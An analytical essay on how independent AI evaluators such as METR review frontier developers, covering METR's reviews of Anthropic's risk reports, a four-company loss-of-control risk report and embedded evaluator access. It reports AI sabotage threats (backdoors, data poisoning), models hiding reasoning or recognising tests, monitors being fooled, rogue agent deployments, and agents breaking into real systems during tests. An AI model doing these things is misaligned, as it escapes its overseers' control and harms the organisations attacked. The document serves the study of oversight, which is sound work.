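Wanting to look accurate can distort judgement in another way. Jeon and Lovo describe a model in which a rating agency cares only about its reputation for having good information. If nearly everyone expects a borrower to repay, the agency ignores its own doubts and gives a good rating, because that is most likely to turn out right. An evaluator who called every AI model safe might likewise have an excellent record until one of them caused a disaster.

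Gujarat also had enough auditors for a lottery. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the factories in the study. AI has only a handful of established evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery for a biological assessment might have only one or two candidates. Excluding evaluators with conflicts of interest would leave even fewer. Random checks are also a weaker threat when each evaluator publishes few reports. If 20% of reports were checked, as in Gujarat, an evaluator that publishes two major reports a year would have only a 36% chance of facing at least one check that year. Someone would have to recheck most of the important reports for the threat to be serious.

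Secrecy makes it harder to check an AI evaluator's work than a pollution auditor's. The colleges could turn up unannounced and sample a chimney. A second AI evaluator would need the developer's permission, an account or a company laptop, a non-disclosure agreement and probably the same confidential documents as the first. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. The second evaluator could work under the same restrictions, but the developer would have more reason to object as more people saw its secrets.

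Pooled payment is the easiest part to copy, and METR's refusal of developers' fees already achieves some of the same independence. Random assignment would address evaluators' dependence on being invited back, which is the greater weakness. It worked in Gujarat because factories were legally required to accept the auditor assigned to them. Without such a requirement, a developer could reject an assigned evaluator, or admit one and show it very little. Developers could jointly promise to accept whichever evaluator an independent body chose, but each would be tempted to make an exception when it most disliked the choice.

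The AI evaluators in the public record also differ greatly from Gujarat's auditors, who invented measurements on a large scale. The known problems in AI evaluation are narrower questions, less time, missing evidence and perhaps a gentler tone. The reforms that eliminated most of the fraud in Gujarat may therefore correct less in AI, and backchecks of the tests an evaluator ran would not reveal the tests it had no chance to run.

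Even completely frank reports might change little. Gujarat's factories cleaned up only where an accurate report was likely to bring a severe penalty. A developer that can ignore a bad evaluation without penalty is like a factory just over the pollution limit, which was unlikely to be punished severely.

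## METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Together they are probably the best public evidence of what happens when an evaluator keeps criticising the same developer. In each one, METR explained what Anthropic had shown it and how much control Anthropic had over the text. Appendices to the first three reviews give the dates of the main exchanges.

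Each time, METR looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's argument and did not build its own case from scratch.

| Published | Subject | What Anthropic gave METR | Anthropic's control over the review | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full and redacted drafts, an internal review, written answers, calls with staff | Checked it before publication; changed nothing | Low |
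| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full draft, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one point | Very low but not negligible |
| 8 May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | A private supplement with survey questions and monitoring results | Could veto or redact; did neither | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
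| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither | Low |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 report | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

### The pilot and a mistaken answer

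Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later contain. They considered nine ways a model could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the data used to train its successors.

METR began work on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research about tests of an early version of Opus 4. METR gave Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5, and asked the company to let its employees read the answers. Employees who knew an answer was false could then have objected.

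One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning while still deceiving people, which makes the reasoning a poorer guide to its motives. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

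METR's question exposed the mistake only because Anthropic looked into it honestly. METR could not inspect the training itself or directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for each model. To check for misrepresentation, it had arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies. METR warned at the time that it had taken many claims on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

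Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It concluded that the redactions were justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an unpublished estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4.

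METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, though it thought Anthropic was too confident in its ability to notice a model hiding bad intentions. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of the others. METR disclosed these totals in a footnote, but readers could not see most of what Anthropic had corrected.

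### Why METR published two versions

METR made the corrections visible in its next review. It received Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version and recommended that readers use the first review, because it covered the original report.

There is a good case for publishing both reviews. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have submitted a weak argument, let METR repair it, and taken credit for the result. Readers would have learned little about how well Anthropic catches its own mistakes, which matters because most of its safety decisions get no outside review. But a review of the first version alone would have criticised passages that Anthropic had since rewritten. Publishing both also gives the developer a reason to fix problems,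 since readers can see the fixes.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant issues and six minor ones that the revisions resolved. One significant issue was that Anthropic had concentrated on misalignment from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training could also produce it. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough what capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

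METR marked several further points that it had dropped or downgraded because of something Anthropic told it privately. Readers have to take METR's word for these changes. But Anthropic also privately told METR things that did not help its case, including that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and that an automated search for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of Anthropic's training environments. A developer trying to game the review would probably have withheld both.

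METR's most serious remaining objections were that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests and behave well for that reason, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. In its review of the revised report, METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

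### The survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

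In March METR pointed out that this overstated the result. Three people had initially answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. METR believed then that all five had given reassuring answers only after Anthropic contacted them. For the May review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and told it that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question. METR might never have learned of the error if it had reviewed only one report.

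METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies worse problems with the survey itself. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that the chance was below 50%, so someone who put it at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it near zero. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether the model belonged at a higher danger level, and the table containing the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but METR had seen only summaries of what was said.

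METR also thought Anthropic had addressed the wrong question by arguing that the model could not fully automate AI research. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers as full automation.

METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate research in any key field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. This criticism is more serious than it may seem given METR's agreement. A developer needs to know the risk before it releases a model, when there are no months of public use to examine, and the same survey could give equally reassuring results for a dangerous model.

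METR again published two versions of its review. The original covered the report as it stood on 27 April, and the update accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The update removed only one significant issue and one minor one. Anthropic could correct its account of the missing answer, but it couldn't fix a badly designed survey by rewriting the report. METR's verdict was the same in both versions.

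Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review, and it had the same power in March. Both times, METR said it wanted future contracts to allow redactions but not vetoes. Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout each review, that the work was under way, so if a review had never appeared, readers could have guessed that Anthropic had vetoed it. That made a veto more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, although Anthropic kept the legal right to use one. It let METR publish the May review without redactions.

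### The August 2026 report

METR split its work on Anthropic's next report into two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, under terms that still gave Anthropic a veto. They said Anthropic's comments had not changed any of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

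The other part, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out of a separate investigation of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, in which METR had much deeper access. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

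According to the public version of the August report, AI sped up Anthropic's researchers by less than twofold, though still by a large amount. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain estimate in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

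The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two, or that Anthropic thought the actual figure might already have passed two. In the pilot, METR had checked whether Anthropic was hiding too much. This time the problem was in a sentence Anthropic had published, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed it.

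Anthropic did not dispute the broader findings. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions about the acceleration matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

### Whether criticism cost METR its access

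Anthropic invited METR back after each of the first three reviews, and in October 2026 it gave METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff. This suggests that Anthropic did not punish harsh reviews by withdrawing access. METR had embarrassed Anthropic in other ways too. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

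The October review was narrower than the ones before it. This is unlikely to have been a mild punishment for the May verdict, because Anthropic was giving METR internal data for the acceleration study at the same time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's analysis of the data ran for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October.

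Three further invitations are still a small sample. If each critical review had carried an independent one in four chance of ending the relationship, the probability of METR being invited back all three times would have been 0.75³, or 42%. If the chance had been one in ten, the probability would have been 73%. The invitations are therefore only weak evidence for the lower risk, and a one in four risk was enough to make the evaluator in the earlier example soften its report.

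Anthropic also had little to gain by retaliating. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in all five reviews. The first three covered models that were already on the market, so they could not delay a launch. The relationship would face a much harder test if, a week before a model's release date, a METR review called it too dangerous to release.

Anthropic's own policy is one of several other explanations for why METR's access grew. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which accompanied the February 2026 report, provides for a risk report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside reviews of these reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stresses that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and reads it as a plan that depends on trust, not a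 set of commitments. Even so, having announced the plan, Anthropic would attract attention if the reviews stopped. The policy helps explain why Anthropic kept inviting reviewers, but not why it chose METR or gave up its veto.

Public pressure is a better explanation for the veto. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its first search had missed some relevant records, and it found the fourth case only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. By autumn Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to show that outsiders were checking its work.

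But the pressure can't explain all of Anthropic's cooperation, because some of it came earlier. METR's researcher was testing the monitoring system in March, and Anthropic had already shown METR private material for two reviews. McCandlish said that the acceleration study also began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress, and was separate from the company's September promise to host evaluators.

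Anthropic may also have been preparing for regulation. A company that expects laws like Illinois's SB 315 to require audits can use voluntary reviews to learn which evidence auditors want, and perhaps to persuade legislators that its approach works. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Bowman and colleagues were practising for Anthropic's own policy, and the Trump administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves.

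Finally, Anthropic may have given METR more access because it already trusted it. METR had tested an early version of Claude, and in September 2023 it published an argument for responsible scaling policies. Anthropic now writes its risk reports under such a policy. Anthropic's treatment of SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is consistent with this explanation. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after seeing how the review goes.

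Trust probably explains why Anthropic turned to METR first, and public pressure from the events of the summer probably explains why METR's terms improved so quickly in the autumn. METR kept Anthropic's secrets and made criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair, which is how repeated dealing ought to earn trust. But it also never told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous, so a developer that wanted a tolerable critic would have been just as happy to invite it back. SecureBio now has to publish its findings knowing that its future access depends partly on what Anthropic thinks of them.

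## METR's risk report on four companies

While Anthropic could still veto METR's reviews of its risk reports, METR was working on a larger report that no company could veto. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR had said it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of how likely the whole industry was to lose control of its AI in the near term. It persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a joint pilot. The *Frontier Risk Report* appeared on 19 May 2026 and, according to the law firm Neal & Leroy, is more than 300 pages long.

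METR's report covers the AI agents that the four companies use internally, including unreleased models. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have made the deployment very hard to shut down.

### How the pilot worked

METR negotiated a pilot agreement with help from its lawyers. Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR also drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and incidents the companies had reported to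 it privately.

METR could not have obtained some of this evidence by testing public models. It thought that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work, partly because of what it knew about how the companies had built their models. None of their most capable models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. But METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look easy to follow. That part of the argument depended on the developers' honesty, as with OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

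The companies' power over the report shrank as the work went on:

| Stage | What METR did | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment, covering 16 February to 16 March | Tested models and gathered information | Leave without the public being told |
| Private reports | Wrote a separate report for each company | Leave without the public being told |
| Approval of information | Asked each company what non-public information it could publish | Redact or anonymise information, or leave before approving any |
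| Courtesy draft, a week before the planned publication date | Sent the companies the public report | Comment, but not block it |
| Publication, 19 May | Released the report | Respond in public |

Each company decided which facts to release before METR sent it the draft of the public report. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could not then block them. METR told the companies that it was sending the draft to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and in the final week it made only minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

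Under the pilot agreements, a company that objected could withdraw its own information but couldn't suppress what METR had learned from the others. If METR had instead needed every company's approval to publish the report, and each had independently been 90% likely to agree, the chance of all four agreeing would have been only 66%.

METR also assessed whole companies instead of one model at a time, using a process it could repeat periodically. This freed both sides from the pressure of a launch date, but the report can be out of date when it appears. METR published nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

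### What a silent exit hides

The agreements let any company leave, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for publication. The private reports came before that point, so a company could have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn. METR says it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies.

The option to leave quietly probably made it easier for the companies to join. The process had no established template, and none of them could know what METR would find. A company that expected bad publicity if it left might have refused to start, and METR would have learned nothing about its internal models.

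The drawback is that readers can't tell from the report whether any company left. It would name the same four participants if a fifth had pulled out after reading its own private report. Suppose five companies had joined, and each had an independent one in five chance of a finding bad enough to make it leave. The chance that at least one left would be 67%. If any did, the public would see only the less embarrassing results, and an assessment meant to describe the whole industry would make it look safer than it was.

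There is no evidence that any company left, but outsiders have little way to check. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with Amazon as well as the four companies in the report. Amazon may have worked with METR on a different exercise, but without a public list of the companies that began this one, readers can't rule out a withdrawal.

The right to leave also gave companies bargaining power when they decided what METR could publish. If METR pressed too hard for one embarrassing detail, it risked losing the chance to publish everything else it had learned about that company. A company didn't have to threaten to leave for METR to consider this risk.

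METR could have let companies withdraw from the pilot but announced at the start which ones were taking part. Anthropic accepted a similar arrangement when it let METR say publicly that reviews of Anthropic's own reports were under way. If a company had then withdrawn from the pilot, readers would have noticed and asked why. Some companies might have declined to join on those terms, and METR may have been right to put participation first in an initial attempt. The reason for doing so becomes weaker once the companies have been through the process and know what to expect.

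### Redactions and restraint

Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. The statement at the top of the report says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions.

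This let the companies show METR sensitive material without committing to publish it, and METR did not have to negotiate a public explanation for every cut. But METR says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and it did not note all of these cuts. A reader who found little support for one of those claims could not tell whether METR lacked evidence or a company had removed it.

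Relevance to the overall conclusion is also a narrow test. Suppose one company had been careless about monitoring its agents. That might not change the conclusion that agents at all four companies could start small rogue deployments, but it would matter to that company's employees and to any regulator. METR could leave this out and its redaction statement would still be true.

METR says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because of its relationships with the companies. Concern for those relationships also affected the report's criticism. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

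A careful researcher might leave out such claims anyway, and doing so protected METR from disputes over points it couldn't prove. But METR mentions these omissions as an effect of its relationships, which suggests that it might otherwise have included some of the claims. If METR kept equally weak claims in a company's favor, the report would make that company look better than the evidence justified.

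METR also tried to avoid obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. This made it easier for competitors to take part, since none had to worry that METR would rank it last. Comparisons could also have been misleading, because METR knew much more about Anthropic's monitoring than about the other companies'. An Anthropic employee had separately started the exercise in which a METR researcher attacked the company's monitoring from inside, and the report discusses the results. In *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin warned viewers not to conclude that Anthropic was uniquely vulnerable, since it was just the first company to invite such a test.

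But people who have to decide which company to trust need comparisons. Wiblin made his own comparison of how companies control access to their models' weights. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, while Meta had none as far as he knew. If a report doesn't make such differences clear, companies with better safeguards get little credit for them, and the others feel little pressure to improve.

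### Who needed the other more

A commenter on METR's announcement thought the footnote about these concessions might be the most important part of the report, and concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR needs a company's cooperation to study its unreleased models, but the company doesn't need METR to build or use them. Some experts told Reuters in October 2026 that without agreed standards and legislation, companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, who described watching outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access and scope. Balesni has a dispute with OpenAI, but the description fits the concessions that METR disclosed.

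METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these concessions. It says the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. The companies also no longer had a right of approval, which METR calls "a meaningful improvement". The change is large, since METR had no right to publish its findings when it tested GPT-4 and Claude. METR also acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

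OpenAI and Anthropic kept approval rights over other METR reviews. METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a month after the four-company report came out, and Anthropic kept its veto over METR's review of its misalignment evidence until October. The companies may have accepted the pilot's terms because they could leave, could remove their own information, and would face any criticism alongside three competitors. A company reviewed alone would have less protection, so it would have more reason to keep a veto.

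Even so, METR's general conclusion was more believable because the companies had lost the right to approve it, so none of them could soften it or stop METR from publishing it. METR also published a conclusion that was uncomfortable for all four. The concessions make the report less informative mainly about individual companies, because the redactions, anonymity and avoidance of comparisons remove the most information there.

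METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public in future assessments, whoever conducts them. Evaluators could then object to redactions more easily, because they could cite an agreed rule instead of asking for a favour. METR also wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of how companies use AI internally.

### The planned second round

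In May 2026 METR tentatively planned to run a similar process late in the year, and 80,000 Hours said any willing company could take part. No second four-company round had publicly begun by late November. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two completed exercises, the pilot and one that ran from August to October. The second was the study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

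Another round could be under way in private. If METR again let companies withdraw without public notice, it would have to avoid announcing who had joined until the companies had approved their information for publication. Any terms companies have agreed for a new round are not public. METR has published a proposal for how developers could work with it on three subjects: misaligned behaviour by their internal agents, whether those agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the companies' own research.

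On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments inside the company. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the monitoring results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, called the scope extremely narrow. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

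The terms Apollo announced for its own assessment would fix one of the pilot's weaknesses. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce has less freedom than METR had in the pilot, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

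These agreements may reveal more about OpenAI than the pilot did, but they can't show whether its problems are common across the industry. Closer work with individual companies could also make another joint assessment harder. In October, Reuters reported that companies and evaluators were discussing a rule barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has only about fifty staff, so it might struggle to find enough experienced people for four companies at once.

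## Evaluators with staff-level access at Anthropic

For most of its reviews of Anthropic, METR read what the company sent and asked questions about it. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with close to staff-level access, and can come across evidence that nobody thought to send. Anthropic embedded a METR team in October 2026. It had publicly promised to do so a month earlier, then apparently bargained privately for more control than the promise suggested.

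### The September pledges

Amodei (2026) made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay dated 12 September. He argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

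Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require it of other companies.

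The other two steps depend heavily on the first. A company that slows down falls behind any rival that only pretends to, so each needs a way to check on the others. Evaluators who can see training runs raise the chance that somebody notices a breach. Amodei therefore proposed that they do more than test models before release. They would also check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts".

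Sam Altman called employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". It wanted assessors and developers to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, and the developer could protect sensitive information.

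A developer could keep either pledge and still remove most of a report. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", but a key finding could be one sentence about the level of risk or all the evidence behind it. OpenAI's exception for sensitive information could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator sees.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want everyone to slow down, and may also profit if they do. Evaluators inside Anthropic could help outsiders judge whether the company itself was slowing down, if the evaluators were free to report what they found.

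### The negotiations in October

On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. One of the two people said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

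The companies feared that embedded staff would take their secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Someone familiar with earlier dealings with the companies described a problem that better security can't solve: a trade secret may also be evidence about risk. For example, Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, but an evaluator needs them to work out why its models are improving so quickly.

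Neither company flatly denied the report. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions with evaluators, which leaves open that it accurately described some of them. Anthropic also said the evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but a company without that right can still insist on broad powers to redact.

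The report relies on anonymous sources, who may have wanted to strengthen one side's position. But it fits what the two companies had asked for before. Both had held approval rights over METR's work earlier that year, so it would have been natural for their lawyers to start from similar terms.

Nobody could have sued Amodei for breaking his promise, but it probably still affected the talks. An evaluator could compare the draft contract with what he had said, and Anthropic would have looked bad if the talks had collapsed over editorial control. Publicity may have added to the pressure. The reported change of position came before Reuters published its story, but Reuters may already have been asking questions. METR set out its proposed terms on 14 October, and Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. OpenAI signed its agreements for assessments inside the company a month later.

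### Three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes the usual case for outside review, that evaluators can examine what the company can't publish and tell the public their conclusions. Its stated aim is to narrow the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding.

Reuters describes three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Redactions | Who is in it |
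|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval, so it hardly needs a separate right to redact | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed | Anthropic can require them; the evaluator can challenge them in public | No evaluator announced |
| Third | Close to an employee's | No approval needed | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance; the evaluator can challenge them in public | METR |

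An evaluator gains the freedom to publish when it moves from the first tier to the second, and mainly gets to see more when it moves from the second to the third. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an Accenture business, to evaluate it. Anthropic has not said publicly which tier it would put Faculty in, but it described all its partnerships other than METR's as early and more limited. It was also talking to Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked.

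Anthropic still held a veto over the misalignment review that METR published five days after the announcement, so METR did not get the best terms for all its work at once. An evaluator's freedom can depend on which contract covers a piece of work.

### Trust as a written rule

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and established a working relationship. Familiarity had probably shaped many earlier agreements without anyone saying so, but Anthropic stated as a rule that evaluators have to earn the freedom to publish.

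Such a rule makes sense because a newcomer may misread an internal document or not realise that a harmless-looking figure reveals a trade secret. Anthropic can't take back a secret once it is public, so the right of approval limits the damage while Anthropic finds out how careful the evaluator is. With this right, Anthropic may also admit organisations it would otherwise turn away, which matters because there are so few established evaluators.

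Anthropic also learns how agreeable an evaluator is, which could bias its promotions. If it promoted 90% of tactful newcomers but only 60% of blunt newcomers who were just as careful, a pool that began half tactful would be 60% tactful after one promotion and 69% after two. This could happen without Anthropic punishing anyone or noticing the pattern. Evaluators who understood this effect would have a reason to be tactful from the start.

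Readers can't easily correct for this, because they see only the first-tier reports that Anthropic approves.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Evaluators in the first tier don't have that freedom to publish, so the tier looks like a stopgap. SecureBio is still in the first tier, although it has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

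Anthropic could make the rule much fairer without giving confidential material to evaluators it doesn't know. It could say what an evaluator has to do to move up a tier, such as keeping confidential material safe through two reviews, and set a date on which its own right to approve reports expires. It could also let first-tier evaluators announce that it had refused to approve a report.

### What METR's team can see

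Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This may matter as much as the formal access, because staff may mention problems that nobody wrote down, such as a test that never worked properly.

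Customer data, legally privileged material, and the models' architecture (the design of their networks) remain off limits. The first two would rarely affect a risk assessment, but architecture sometimes would, because a model that could reason at length without writing its thoughts down would be much harder to monitor. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter.

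METR's six-person team has signed binding agreements and works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees. The separation protects Anthropic, but the team can't freely ask METR's other specialists for a second opinion or compare its findings with what colleagues know about OpenAI. METR might learn a lot about both developers without anyone there being able to combine that knowledge.

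METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can only require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, these include the three kinds of information that are already off limits. If those were the only categories, Anthropic would have very little to remove. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic took out. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope of the work, its access and other limitations.

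Security specialists disagreed about how much the arrangement would achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied, in effect, that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and said a press release would not disclose what they missed. He thought the real test was whether Anthropic would add evaluators as its models became more capable.

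Krell is right about the scale. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. At that rate, six people could complete around eleven such studies a year if they did nothing else. That would be enough to examine Anthropic's most important safety claims, but far too few to check its day-to-day behavior. The team will have to choose what to examine, so its freedom to set its own priorities matters a great deal.

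### The developer still chooses

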